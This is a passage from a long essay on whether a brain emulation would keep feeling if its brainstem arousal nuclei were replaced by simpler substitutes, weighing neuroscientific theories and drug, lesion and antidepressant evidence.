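Combining information for a decision doesn't obviously have to feel like anything, which is the weak point of Merker's argument. Barron and Klein have applied his reasoning to insects, whose central complex also models the moving animal in its surroundings. Anyone who thinks this function alone is enough for experience should take seriously their conclusion that insects can have experiences, and should also accept that an emulation could carry out the same function with different parts.

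### Currents that animals seek or avoid

Panksepp based this argument on experiments that electrically stimulated emotional circuits deep in animals' brains. Animals will work to switch on some of these currents, and they learn to escape or avoid others. The current provides no food and causes no injury, so Panksepp inferred that the brain activity it causes feels good or bad in itself.

Jaak Panksepp described separate circuits for fear, rage, attachment and play, each with its own neuromodulators and receptors. Another circuit, which he called SEEKING, uses dopamine and makes an animal explore. In Solms's account, a bodily need such as hunger triggers this exploration through the arousal system. An emulation with a constant dopamine value would therefore have the same urge to explore whether it was starving or full.

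Working for a current doesn't by itself prove that a rat enjoys it, since a simple computer program can also learn to repeat whatever raises a number. We naturally conclude that the rat enjoys it because its brain is built much like ours.

### A map of the body

Damasio holds that a feeling registers the state of the body on a scale of values, with pleasure when the chances of survival and reproduction improve and displeasure when they worsen. Solms reports that Damasio strengthened the theory when he accepted Panksepp's evidence that feelings are generated by the brainstem and the limbic system, a group of structures between the brainstem and the cortex.

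On Damasio's theory, the brainstem's registering of the heart and the rest of the body is part of the feeling of fear. He could still agree that the racing heart itself is not part of fear's physical basis.

According to Sal-Sarria and colleagues, Singer and Damasio have recently claimed that signals from the organs travel slowly, along fibres with little or no insulation, while fast, insulated fibres serve the cortex. The organ signals also spread by volume transmission and by ephaptic coupling, in which the electric field of one fibre affects its neighbours without a synapse. Neural and chemical signals mix in the nucleus tractus solitarius, a cell group in the medulla, and Sal-Sarria and colleagues suggest that they also mix in the periaqueductal grey.

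This complicates emulation because the wiring diagrams builders rely on don't show ephaptic coupling or volume transmission. Builders could still write equations for both, but if Singer and Damasio are right, the missing data matter most in the brainstem, the part of the brain that emulation plans are most likely to simplify.

### Feeling as regulation

Solms developed his theory with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It starts from homeostasis, the process that keeps quantities such as body temperature within safe limits. Homeostasis alone isn't enough for feeling, and Solms says that thermostats are not conscious. People also don't feel their blood pressure, although their brains constantly regulate it.

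Solms thinks feeling begins when automatic responses stop working. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an animal in a burning building. Breathing normally needs no attention, but no reflex will fix the bad air, so the animal has to try things it has never tried. Its feeling of suffocation grows or fades with each attempt, so it can learn whether the attempt is helping before it is too late.

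The theory has a mathematical form. Let e be the prediction error, the gap between what the senses report and what the brain predicted. Let ω be the precision, which is the weight or confidence that the brain gives to that error. For a single signal, the free energy F, roughly a measure of how badly the predictions are doing, is

F = ½(ωe² − ln ω)

The brain can lower F by acting on the world or by revising its beliefs. Both changes are proportional to the error e times its weight ω, so an error with no weight has no effect on either. The brain can also lower F by changing ω itself, at a rate of ½(1/ω − e²), until ω = 1/e². Solms matches the rule for action with motivation, the rule for belief with perception and the rule for ω with affect. He also identifies ω with the gain that the arousal nuclei set in cortical neurons.

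For example, suppose the error in some signal is usually 0.5. The weight settles at 1/0.5² = 4, and F is about −0.2. Then something unexpected happens and the error jumps to 2. If the weight stays at 4, F rises to 7.3. If the weight can change, it falls to 0.25 and F comes down to 1.2. The fall in the weight is a loss of confidence, and Solms holds that growing uncertainty of this kind feels bad and shrinking uncertainty feels good.

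Taken literally, these rules imply that a suffocating animal would pay less and less attention to its lack of oxygen, because a large and lasting error lowers the weight on its own signal. Solms avoids this problem by adding that an animal's species fixes the priority of its bodily needs and that its situation determines which need it feels. Both additions are reasonable, but they aren't in the equations, which he describes as "broad-brushstroke".

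The argument that this function must be felt is more doubtful. Solms says that seeing and remembering can happen unconsciously, so it makes sense to ask why they are ever conscious, whereas nobody has heard of a feeling that isn't felt. That is true by definition, but it doesn't show that the process in the equations is a feeling. Solms grants that evolution could conceivably have found an unfelt way to do the same job, and replies that this has no bearing on how vertebrates do it.

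### The 2026 subcortical model

Sal-Sarria and colleagues, including Solms, propose that the arousal system keeps the brain awake, while the periaqueductal grey makes the waking state pleasant or unpleasant. The periaqueductal grey suits this role because it receives signals from the hypothalamus, amygdala, prefrontal cortex and insula (a fold of cortex that processes signals from the body), and because stimulating it produces emotional behaviour. Stimulating one column of it typically makes an animal flee or cry out, while stimulating another makes it freeze.

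Sal-Sarria and colleagues add their own argument from development, concluding that feeling most likely begins in the last third of pregnancy, well before the cortex is mature. Noradrenaline and serotonin cells appear six to eight weeks into pregnancy, long before the cortex has formed its layers. Sometime between 23 and 28 weeks, the fetus becomes able to stop responding to a repeated vibration and respond again to a new one, and by 28 weeks it alternates between active and quiet sleep.

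This evidence is suggestive at best, because the fetal cortex is immature rather than absent. The researchers themselves link the bursts of EEG activity at 24 weeks to growing connections between the thalamus and cortex and within the cortex, so a fetus at 30 weeks can't show what a brainstem does alone.

### Children born without most of the cortex

Children with hydranencephaly are better evidence. In this condition, fluid replaces most of the cerebral hemispheres before birth, but the brainstem usually survives. Shewmon and colleagues (1999) assessed four such children under nearly ideal conditions and judged all four conscious by the ordinary standards of a neurological examination. The children had musical preferences, responded to pain and could tell familiar people from strangers.

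Merker, whose account Solms quotes, looked at more children, but less formally. Starting in February 2003, he read more than 26,000 emails in an internet group for parents and carers and saved about 1,200 with informative observations. In October 2004, he spent a week with five of the families during their group visit to Disney World and recorded four hours of video. The children were between ten months and five years old.

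They smiled and laughed, and they fussed, arched their backs or cried when they disliked something. During a game with a familiar adult, some went from smiling to giggling to great excitement. They preferred particular toys, tunes and videos. Some kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise or used switches to turn on a favourite toy, so they had probably learned that their actions had effects.

Merker also gave weight to the children's absence seizures, brief lapses in which they stopped responding. Parents noticed these at once and knew when a child was "back". He argued that a child who can be absent must be present at other times. But the parents saw responsiveness come and go, and responsiveness might not involve experience.

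The evidence is limited. Merker kept fewer than one in twenty of the messages, choosing those that were informative. Parents know their children better than doctors do, but they also have strong reasons to see a smile as a sign of consciousness. Aleman and Merker's survey of families (2014) is open to the same bias because it also relies on families' reports.

### Was the cortex really gone?

Brain scans of children in this group show some remaining cortex. *An evidence-based critical review of the mind-brain identity theory* suggests that a remnant of the frontal lobe, visible in one scan, could be producing the child's awareness. Nobody can rule this out. The explanation seems strained to me if the remnant is small and badly connected, since it would have to account for laughter, musical taste and recognition of people. But a remnant that has developed alongside damage from before birth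 may do more than the same tissue would in an adult.

In animals, experimenters can remove the whole cortex and check afterwards that it is gone. Solms reports that these animals lose their memories and become excessively emotional, but don't fall into a coma. Damasio and Carvalho find that the animals still pursue goals coherently, behavior they call "consistent with feelings and consciousness".

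*Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* disputes part of this evidence. It defends the consensus that human experience requires the cortex, and reports that the rats Merker first relied on had lost more than their cortex. Merker later described them as mesencephalic, meaning that they were functioning with only the midbrain and the structures below it. He took this as a sign that the midbrain alone is enough for consciousness.

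The correction could strengthen or weaken Merker's case. If the rats' behaviour is a sign of feeling, then feeling needs even less of the brain than he had claimed. But if it seems absurd that an animal with only a midbrain feels anything, then the behaviour isn't a good sign of feeling in decorticate rats either.

Klemm (2011), in *Neural representations of the sense of self*, objects that the brainstem and thalamus lack the complex network architecture of the cortex, so he thinks they are unlikely to do more than limited conscious processing. Solms and Merker could still be right, because they don't claim that a brainstem can support experiences as complex as enjoying a novel, and a simple feeling of thirst might need only limited processing.

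Solms also doubts that the cortex has any special property that makes it conscious. If surgeons remove the left hemisphere early enough, the right can take over its functions, and auditory cortex comes to support vision when experimenters redirect the optic nerve to it. He concludes that the cortex is flexible memory space that the brainstem uses. But these facts are also compatible with all of the cortex generating experience, with its inputs determining what the experience is about.

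### Stimulation in patients who can talk

Solms reports that electrically stimulating the periaqueductal grey, the arousal nuclei and the limbic circuits connected to them produces powerful emotions, which human patients describe in words. He cites Panksepp's review of the evidence and a report by Blomstedt and colleagues, and says that no higher standard of proof is possible for the claim that these structures generate feelings.

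The reports are good evidence that stimulating the brainstem causes feelings, but they do little to show where the feelings arise, because the patients also have a cortex, which the stimulation can reach through fibres running up from the brainstem. Similarly, pressing on a closed eye makes people see light, but few neuroscientists conclude that the experience arises in the eye.

Solms replies that the same effects occur without a cortex, so the cortex can't be producing them. However, children and animals without a cortex show emotional behaviour but can't report feelings, and all the reports come from patients who have a cortex. His conclusion depends on assuming that the same inner state lies behind both the behaviour and the reports.

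Joseph LeDoux and Richard Brown (2017) reject that assumption. On their view, subcortical circuits produce emotional behaviour, such as freezing or flight, while the feeling of fear arises in the cortex. A child with hydranencephaly would laugh without any accompanying feeling, much as a person's hand jerks back from a hot stove before the pain arrives. LeDoux and Brown can therefore accept every observation that Merker and Shewmon made.

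Against this, Solms cites patients who have lost the prefrontal lobes and the insula, the parts of the cortex to which such theories assign feeling. These patients still report feelings and are, if anything, too emotional. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* reprints part of Damasio's interview with a man who had lost the insula on both sides of his brain to a viral infection. The man said he had a sense of self, and when the interviewer suggested that his mind belonged to someone else, he asked when the transplant had been.

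This case is strong evidence against the theory that feeling needs the insula in particular, but according to the article, it disproves only that version of the cortical view. The man had plenty of other cortex, and he needed it to make the joke.

The dispute depends on whether a child with almost no cortex feels amused when she laughs. If so, Koch's claim that the brainstem only enables the cortex to feel can't be generally true. If not, the case for the brainstem loses its main support. One could reasonably lean towards thinking that these children have feelings, because their behaviour is varied, fits the situation and changes with learning, whereas reflexes tend to be rigid. But this evidence isn't conclusive.

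The children have a brainstem and little cortex, whereas the emulation would have a complete cortex and a substitute for part of the brainstem. If the children do feel, that could show that a brainstem is enough for some feeling. It wouldn't rule out feeling in a cortex with a good substitute, because feeling might arise in more than one place. Solms argues that it can't, since brainstem damage removes consciousness and cortical damage doesn't. But the enabling view also predicts coma after brainstem damage.

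### What a substitute would have to do

The theories have different consequences for a builder. The theorists weren't thinking about replacement levels, so the entries below are inferences.

| Theory | What the emulation needs besides cortex and thalamus | Lowest adequate level for the arousal nuclei |
|---|---|---|
| Merker | The superior colliculus, the periaqueductal grey and the hypothalamus | Probably 4 |
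| Panksepp | The emotional circuits, with their peptides | 4, or 5 for the dopamine cells |
| Damasio | A body, and the nuclei that register it | 4, if a simulated body counts |
| Solms and Friston | Bodily needs, and something that compares them | 4 |
| Sal-Sarria and colleagues | The periaqueductal grey | Unclear, possibly 1 |

The last entry is low because, in the 2026 model, the arousal system supplies wakefulness and the periaqueductal grey supplies the feeling. A builder who emulated the periaqueductal grey cell by cell might then be able to use a crude signal for the rest. But Sal-Sarria and colleagues also say that the two systems together are the minimum for sentience, and that the arousal system carries emotional tone, so they might well reject this reading.

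At level 1 the builder fixes the precision weight ω, which keeps the rules for action and belief in Solms's equations but deletes the rule he identifies with affect. At levels 2 and 3 ω varies, but not in response to error. Solms says it is easy to imagine an organism or machine with preset precision, and that its responses would be automatic, like those of much of the human nervous system. Such an emulation might see, talk and solve problems while nothing felt good or bad to it.

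That conclusion may be too strong. The Shine model showed that holding neuromodulators constant doesn't completely fix gain, so a cortex under constant neuromodulation would keep some ability to adjust its own weights. Solms's theory doesn't specify how much adjustment is enough for feeling.

At level 4 the weight responds to the emulation's own errors again. If the regulating function constitutes feeling, it shouldn't matter whether cells in the pons or a formula carries it out. But the formula would have to do more than raise noradrenaline when the amygdala is active. It would need a simulated body that can run short of water, oxygen and warmth, a separate value for each need, and a way of choosing between them. Solms places that choice mainly in the periaqueductal grey, so the builder must either emulate that region or include its function in the formula.

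His account also implies that deleting the nuclei and playing their recorded signals back to the cortex would remove affect, whereas on the enabling view nothing would be lost. If affect is the adjusting of ω in response to error, it ends when nothing adjusts ω, even though the emulation would still say that it was afraid.

In Damasio's theory, the body matters more than the formula. An emulation with no bodily signals would have nothing to map, and one with a constant temperature and heart rate would have a map that never changed. A simulated body that reacts to events would give the brainstem the same signals as a real one. Whether that is enough depends on whether feeling requires living tissue or only signals about it. Damasio also proposes that the brain can map "as if" states of the body, which suggests that the signals may sometimes be enough.

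### Building an agent with needs

Solms and his group in Cape Town have been trying to build a simple artificial agent with feelings. Solms, Grimbly and colleagues describe a program that lives in a virtual world, has three competing needs and "dies" if it fails to meet them. It has no direct access to its simulated body, so it estimates how hungry or thirsty it is from imperfect signals. It prefers actions that it expects to keep it alive and reduce its uncertainty.

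Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) tested one part of the design in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*. Their agent searches a grid of 36 squares for food and water, and has to survive 60 steps. It has four internal senses, one of which is a dummy that provides no useful information. Each sense has a precision, which is the chance that it gives the right reading, and the four precisions can add up to at most 2.6.

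One version of the agent split its precision evenly, so that each sense was right 65 per cent of the time. Another had 90 per cent accuracy for whichever need it currently estimated as most urgent and about 57 per cent for each of the others. Over 100 attempts on each of 11 maps, with 32 repetitions, the even version survived 19.9 per cent of the time and the need-driven version 41.4 per cent. A third version, which gave the extra precision to its least urgent need, did worse than the version that split it evenly. Even a planner that knew exactly how the world worked survived only about 66 per cent of the time.

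The result most relevant to emulations comes from comparing the need-driven version, which is a closed loop, with one that always gave the extra precision to hunger. On easy maps, where hunger was nearly always the main problem, both survived about 83 per cent of the time. When the main need alternated between food and water, the need-driven version did better by 23.5 percentage points.

This is evidence about survival, not direct evidence about feeling. Grimbly and colleagues call their mechanism a computational abstraction and don't present it as a model of any neural system. They also fill the gap in Solms's equations by hand, with a separate rule that picks the most urgent need.

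Solms and colleagues make the claim about feeling and propose a test. Zebrafish return to places where they have received drugs such as cocaine, which have no nutritional value, and many scientists take this as a sign that the drug feels good. In an informal poll at a 2024 conference in Kathmandu, experts on animal and machine consciousness chose this as the most convincing single test. Solms and colleagues predict that their agent would pass it, but report no data. They expect that if a signal had reliably come before relief from a need, the agent would keep going back even when experimenters produced the signal without the relief.

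They expect readers to object that such an agent merely has a hijacked reward signal. They reply that people with addictions have one too, and that every behaviour has some mechanism, so having a mechanism can't count against feeling. This is fair, but it only shows that the test doesn't count against the agent. They then concede that a machine with no experience could pass by having a faulty sensor, and conclude that the mechanism matters rather than the test.

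The argument then depends on whether the mechanism is one of feeling. Solms and colleagues give three reasons to think it is: a shortage of oxygen is bad only from the agent's own point of view, the agent can't treat its needs as interchangeable, and only the most pressing need governs what it does. But a robot vacuum cleaner that estimates its battery charge and dustbin space from poor sensors, and weighs one against the other, comes close to meeting all of these conditions. Solms and colleagues would probably answer that the robot doesn't act on its own uncertainty. An engineer could easily add that, though, and few people would then think it wrong to switch the robot off.

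The neuroscientist Anil Seth objects to the whole approach, arguing in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and that computation may not be enough for it. Solms and colleagues reply that Seth himself concedes that robots with real needs for energy and repair might be "artificially alive" and conscious. But he was referring to physical robots, whereas their agent's hunger is a number in a program, and the computer is no worse off when that number reaches zero. The same would be true of the hunger of an emulated person with a simulated body.

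Nicholas Humphrey, a theoretical psychologist, like Solms, puts feeling before thinking, but he considers felt experience a function of the cortex. Conscium's *Can We Make AIs Sentient* announces a debate between the two for 3 November 2026. Conscium is not a neutral host, since it helps fund the work on the agent and, according to PRISM's podcast transcript *Engineering Consciousness*, Solms is one of its advisers.

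## What happens to emotion when neuromodulators are altered but the cortex is intact?

Solms and his critics disagree about where feelings arise, but drugs, diets and diseases provide evidence that doesn't depend on who is right. They alter neuromodulators in people and animals with an intact cortex, and many of the people can describe how they feel. If a pleasure survives the loss of most of an animal's dopamine, it would probably also survive a crude dopamine setting in an emulation.

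People with lowered neuromodulators are a limited guide to an emulation with fixed levels. Someone with half the usual serotonin still has raphe cells that fire faster or slower in response to events, whereas a fixed setting has the right average but never changes. Hardly any experiments on people have held a neuromodulator signal constant.

### Wanting and liking

Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine ignore nearby food and starve unless someone feeds them, although they can still walk, chew and swallow. Either they no longer enjoy food, or they would enjoy it but aren't motivated to eat it. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, call the enjoyment "liking" and the motivation "wanting". They measured liking by putting a taste into the rat's mouth through a tube and filming its face. Rats stick out their tongues rhythmically for sugar and gape at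 bitter quinine, much as human babies do.

The experimenters injected 28 rats with a toxin that destroys dopamine fibres and 10 with a harmless liquid. Twelve of the 28 refused all food throughout the taste tests and lived on diluted condensed milk given by stomach tube. On average, these 12 had lost 90 per cent of the dopamine in the neostriatum (the larger part of the striatum) and 74 per cent in the nucleus accumbens, a smaller region below it. Eight of the 12 had lost more than 98 per cent in the neostriatum, and three of those eight had lost more than 99 per cent in both regions.

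| Test | Rats without dopamine / controls | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar or quinine in the mouth | 12 / 10 | Normal faces in both groups, with more pleasure reactions to stronger sugar |
| A new sweet drink, followed three times by an injection that causes illness | 8 / 7 | Both groups went from pleasure to disgust reactions, by a similar amount |
| Sugar after diazepam, a sedative that makes food more pleasant to normal rats | 7 / 5 | More pleasure reactions in both groups, by a similar amount |

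The test with the sweet drink shows that these faces were more than reflexes. Rats whose brainstem is disconnected from the forebrain still make faces at tastes, but they don't learn to look disgusted by a drink that made them ill. The rats without dopamine did learn this, so their forebrains were still evaluating the drink.

Only three rats had over 99 per cent loss in both places. Diazepam raised their pleasure reactions from about 4.7 to 14.3, but with so few animals the change was not statistically significant. All three showed more disgust at the drink that had made them ill, though one still made as many pleasure reactions to it as before.

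Measuring enjoyment by how rats lick gives a different result from measuring it by their faces. Drugs that block one family of dopamine receptors make rats lick in shorter bursts, as diluting their sugar does, according to *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy*. This suggests that the drugs make sugar less enjoyable. But a rat has to approach the spout and choose to lick, so *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* argues that licking measures wanting as well as liking. This seems right, and it is a reason to give more weight to the evidence from faces.

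Wanting can also increase without liking. Berridge and Robinson describe rats that ate eagerly while an electric current stimulated the lateral hypothalamus, probably through dopamine fibres. The rats showed no more pleasure reactions than usual and, if anything, slightly more disgust reactions.

In the 1980s, both researchers believed, like most of their field, that dopamine caused pleasure, according to their later review, *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. *What is the role of dopamine in reward* also reports that dopamine-blocking drugs do not reduce people's ratings of pleasure, which is more direct evidence about experience. It lists the euphoria that some dopamine-raising drugs cause as a possible problem for its theory. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of research on the loss of pleasure, concludes that changing dopamine does not reliably change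 liking in animals or humans.

A fixed dopamine setting in an emulation would supply far more dopamine than these rats had, so the emulation probably wouldn't starve when food was available. But its desire for food, like its urge to explore, would not change with hunger. The closest human example is the treatment of Parkinson's disease with dopamine agonists, drugs that act on dopamine receptors more or less steadily, whatever the patient is doing. These drugs help patients move, but in a minority they also cause compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. A dopamine setting that is slightly too high might do the same to an emulated person.

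### Lowering serotonin for a few hours

The brain makes serotonin from tryptophan, an amino acid in food. Researchers can lower a volunteer's serotonin with a drink that contains other amino acids but no tryptophan. The other amino acids compete with the remaining tryptophan to enter the brain, and serotonin production temporarily falls by up to 90 per cent, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Nutritional Influences on the Serotonergic System*. A similar drink lowers noradrenaline and dopamine by leaving out the amino acids that the brain uses to make them.

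*Mood is indirectly related to serotonin, norepinephrine and dopamine levels in humans* (2007) pooled 45 studies that lowered serotonin by diet and 8 that lowered noradrenaline and dopamine.

| Who took the drink | Less serotonin | Less noradrenaline and dopamine |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | No drop in mood | No drop in mood |
| Healthy people with a family history of depression | Slight drop | Slight drop |
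| People who had recovered from depression and took no medication | Moderate drop | No drop |
| Recovered people taking an antidepressant that acts on serotonin | Relapse | No result given |

For healthy people, BrainLine's *Low Serotonin Levels May Not Cause Depression*, which summarises a later review of the evidence, reports one meta-analysis with 566 volunteers. Ten more recent experiments with 407 volunteers also found no effect. The result for people with a family history of depression comes from only 75 people.

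The size of the drop in serotonin seems to matter too. In an experiment with 20 people who had recovered from depression, a drink with 100 grams of amino acids temporarily brought back their symptoms, but a 50-gram drink mostly did not.

A somewhat wrong serotonin setting would therefore probably not make a contented person's emulation miserable within a day. The emulation of someone who has recovered from depression would need more care, because an error that leaves most people unaffected could bring the illness back. A builder who copied the average setting of healthy volunteers might make this error without noticing. The diets also last only hours, so they can't show what a wrong setting would do over a year.

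### Feeling less on antidepressants

Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs) slow the removal of serotonin from the fluid between cells, and people take them for months or years. Many patients say that both their pleasant and unpleasant emotions become flatter. *Optimizing the diagnosis and treatment of depression in primary care*, a review that favours a different antidepressant, vortioxetine, estimates that this happens to 40 to 60 per cent of patients on SSRIs and similar drugs.

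Depression itself also flattens emotion, so the drug may cause only part of the blunting. *Emotional Blunting in Hong Kong Patients with Major Depressive Disorder* reports that 92 per cent of patients had blunted emotions before they took vortioxetine and 27 per cent no longer did after eight weeks, but the study had no comparison group. In a trial in which every patient took vortioxetine, the kinds of blunting that come with depression improved, while results for those usually attributed to drugs were inconclusive (*Emotional Blunting in Depression in the PREDDICT Clinical Trial*). Adolescents on the SSRI sertraline also had lower blunting scores after eight weeks, according to *Antidepressant-Induced Apathy in Adolescents with a Depressive Episode While Taking Sertraline*.

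Healthy volunteers have no depression to confuse the result. Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023), in *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, gave 32 people the SSRI escitalopram and 34 people a placebo for about 26 days. The volunteers then did learning tasks, in which they had to work out which options paid off. In a simplified form, the probability of choosing option A over option B in such a task is

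P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(Q_A − Q_B)))

Here each Q is the value the person has learned to expect from an option, and β is reinforcement sensitivity, or how strongly those values control the choice. The equation gives the S-shaped curve that whole-brain models use for gain. If the Q for A is higher by 0.5, a person with a β of 4 chooses A 88 per cent of the time, and a person with a β of 2 chooses it 73 per cent.

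Escitalopram lowered β by about 2.8 units, with a plausible range from 0.4 to 5.3. Volunteers who took it learned which option was better just as quickly, but chose it less consistently. Langley and colleagues suggest that this may be the blunting that patients describe. But the volunteers did not report feeling less. The groups answered questionnaires similarly, except that the escitalopram group had more difficulty reaching orgasm, and no difference on the emotional tests survived statistical correction.

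Other trials disagree about the drug's effect on learning. In the similar three-week trial in *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram*, it reduced learning from punishment. Berkovitch, Vinckier and colleagues (2026), in *Antidepressant drugs have pharmacological- and time-dependent effects on reinforcement learning*, followed 128 healthy volunteers for eight weeks. By the end, escitalopram had made choices more accurate on one task and less random on another. Less random choices mean a higher β, whereas Langley and colleagues found a lower one. Berkovitch and colleagues stress that the effects changed a great deal over time, so both results could be right.

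Findings from brain scans also conflict. Wall, Demetriou and colleagues, in *Reduced Brain Responsiveness to Emotional Stimuli With Escitalopram But Not Psilocybin Therapy*, showed emotional faces to depressed patients before and after treatment. The SSRI escitalopram reduced the brain's response to all types of face. In the 25 patients who took psilocybin, the response stayed the same or rose slightly, although their depression improved a lot. According to Psychiatric News (2025), earlier studies had also found a weaker amygdala response soon after people started an SSRI. But Lukow, Lowther and colleagues, in *Amygdala activity after subchronic escitalopram administration in healthy volunteers*, found a stronger response in the right amygdala after just over two weeks on the drug. They describe theirs as the best-powered study of an SSRI in healthy people so far.

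The patients' reports are the best evidence that changing the serotonin setting can weaken emotions while someone stays awake, perceptive and able to talk. The volunteer studies make it doubtful that this happens to everyone. An emulation with a wrong serotonin value might notice the change and complain, as patients do. One whose emotions were blunted from the start might not, since it could compare them only with its memories.

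### Emotional memory and akinetic mutism

Noradrenaline may matter more for remembering an emotional event than for feeling it. In 1994 Larry Cahill and colleagues gave volunteers either a placebo or propranolol, which blocks the beta receptors for noradrenaline and adrenaline. The volunteers then saw an illustrated story in which either a boy has a terrible accident or nothing much happens. A week later, the propranolol group remembered less of the accident story than the placebo group but just as much of the uneventful one. The drug had not made the story seem less emotional at the time. Attempts to replicate the result have had mixed success, and propranolol leaves noradrenaline's alpha receptors working, so the study is only a partial guide to an emulation with flat noradrenaline. The result is consistent with the fact that people born without noradrenaline are awake and conscious.

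Akinetic mutism is a much more severe change. Patients lie awake and may follow a visitor with their eyes, but they hardly speak or move of their own accord. Common causes are damage to the anterior cingulate cortex or to the midbrain pathways that carry dopamine to the forebrain. Drugs that imitate dopamine have helped some patients, which makes the condition look like a human version of what happened to the rats that stopped wanting. In 1983, Damasio and Gary Van Hoesen described a woman who had recovered from it. She said that she had been able to follow conversations but had had nothing to say, and that nothing had mattered.

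A stroke had damaged the patient's cortex, so her case does not cleanly show what altered neuromodulators do in an intact brain. Her report is still useful because she was conscious throughout, though her emotions had apparently gone almost flat. An emulation in the same condition could easily look unconscious, as a locked-in patient can.

### Signals from the body

People often write "the brainstem" as if it did one job in emotion. The modulatory nuclei, such as the locus coeruleus and the raphe, adjust how strongly the rest of the brain processes emotional events. Other cell groups carry specific news from the body:

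- The nucleus tractus solitarius receives taste and signals from the heart, lungs and gut.
- The parabrachial nucleus receives many of those signals along with pain and temperature from the spinal cord, and passes them on to the amygdala, hypothalamus and thalamus.
- The periaqueductal grey receives pain signals and can send others down to the spinal cord that dampen the pain.

No global setting can do this second kind of work. Suppose the signals from a sore toe, a full bladder and short breath have strengths of 8, 2 and 1. A gain of 0.5 reduces them to 4, 1 and 0.5, so every feeling is weaker but the sore toe is still the strongest. If the builder leaves out the cells that carry the signals, all three strengths are 0 and no gain can restore them.

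*Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* reports that rats with only a working brainstem, and babies born without most of the forebrain, still make pleased faces at something sweet. It takes this as a sign that the forebrain isn't the only region involved in enjoying sweetness, though LeDoux and Brown would call the faces behaviour without feeling. Berridge and Robinson report that drugs like diazepam increase a rat's pleasure reactions even when applied directly to the hindbrain. They also found that after damage to the ventral pallidum, a small part of the basal ganglia, even sweet food makes rats look disgusted. Liking survives the loss of dopamine, but an emulation of the cortex and thalamus alone would lack several of the structures that liking depends on.

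The parabrachial nucleus contributes to both arousal and emotion. Replacing it with a constant excitatory current to keep the cortex awake would also remove a main route by which pain signals reach the amygdala.

It is harder to tell how much bodily signals contribute to emotion. People with a spinal cord injury at the neck lose most sensation below the injury but still describe fear, joy and grief. However, their vagus nerve, which runs outside the spinal cord, still connects the heart and gut to the nucleus tractus solitarius. These cases are evidence that emotion doesn't need every bodily signal, but they can't show whether it needs some of them.

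### A stubbed toe and a phone call

Nadia is an emulated person. Her builder emulated her whole forebrain, including the amygdala and basal ganglia, and connected the nerves of a simulated body to her thalamus, but she has no nucleus tractus solitarius or periaqueductal grey. At noon she stubs her toe. At three her sister phones to say that their father has cancer.

| Level | What Nadia keeps | What she loses | What supports this |
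|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed settings | A sharp pain in the correct toe; understanding of the news, and probably some sadness | The jolt of alertness after each event; better memory for both; any change in what she wants to do | Known anatomy for the pain; inference from the diet studies for the sadness; the propranolol study for memory |
| 2. Timetable | The same, and a night's sleep after the news | The same, because noon and three o'clock have the settings of any other day | Inference |
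| 3. Regional receptor density | The same, with a more natural balance between, say, the amygdala and visual cortex | The same | Inference |
| 4. Closed loop | The jolt, better memory, and hours of being on edge after the call | Whatever the formula omits, such as peptides | Inference, partly from animal recordings |
| 5. Simulated nuclei | Bursts, and the natural mixture of chemicals | Little on the chemical side, if the data are good | Inference |

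The toe hurts in the right place even at level 1 because one set of pain fibres runs from the spinal cord directly to the thalamus. Whether Nadia would mind the pain is much less certain. She would almost certainly say "ow", since the emulated cortex would process the pain much as the original did. But if Solms is right, at levels 1 to 3 she would say it without feeling anything. The drug and diet evidence is mildly against him, since people with large changes in one modulator still mind things. However, their other modulators still respond to events, whereas Nadia's would not.

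Without a periaqueductal grey, Nadia also can't dampen her own pain, unless her cortex and thalamus can do so by themselves. Someone who stubs a toe while running from a fire may hardly notice the pain until later, but Nadia would feel it at full strength.

The missing bodily pathways affect her reaction to the phone call more than the missing chemicals do. At level 4, the formula could make her simulated heart pound, but signals from the heart would have no normal route back to her forebrain. She might understand that the news is terrible without feeling her stomach lurch. Level 5 would not fix this, because neither of the missing cell groups belongs to the arousal system. Even a level 1 emulation could produce the lurch if it included both groups, although its fixed noradrenaline setting would make the lurch oddly calm.

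### Which feelings depend on timing

Affect seems robust where a modulator only adjusts a signal that other cells carry. Circuits from the hindbrain to the ventral pallidum make a taste pleasant, and in the rats they worked with very little dopamine. In people without a history of depression, ordinary mood persists for hours with much less serotonin. The accident story was still upsetting when noradrenaline's beta receptors were blocked. For these feelings, a roughly correct constant level of the modulator would probably be enough, as long as the emulation includes the circuits themselves.

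Wanting and emotional memory depend on when the modulator arrives, and a constant signal can't reproduce that timing even at exactly the right average level. The evidence is mixed on how much modulators affect the strength of feeling in general, because SSRIs seem to change it in many patients but volunteers mostly don't notice a difference.

An emulation with flat dopamine might enjoy a meal it was given but rarely think to cook one. A builder could easily miss this, because in most tests the experimenter provides the reward.

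## How could one test whether a replacement preserved consciousness and feeling?

Ordinary tests could miss a loss of wanting, so a better test would compare copies of one emulation. The builder saves the emulation's complete state and gives each copy a different arousal system, from simulated nuclei (level 5) down to fixed settings (level 1). The copies start with the same memories, synapses and simulated body, so a consistent difference between the levels has to come from the replacement.

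Copies at the same level will also diverge, because small random differences grow in a system like a brain, so the builder needs several copies at each level. Suppose twenty level 5 copies recall an average of 30 words from a list and twenty level 1 copies recall 28, with a standard deviation of about 3 words at each level. The gap of 2 words is about twice its standard error (3 × √(2/20) ≈ 0.95), which is suggestive. With five copies at each level, the standard error would be 1.9 and the same gap could easily be due to chance. Failing to detect a difference with so few copies would therefore be weak evidence that there was none.

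The level 5 copies also have to be accurate enough to serve as a standard. If the builder guessed badly about how the nuclei work, a simpler copy that differs from a level 5 copy could be closer to the original person, so it helps to have tested that person before the scan.

### What to compare

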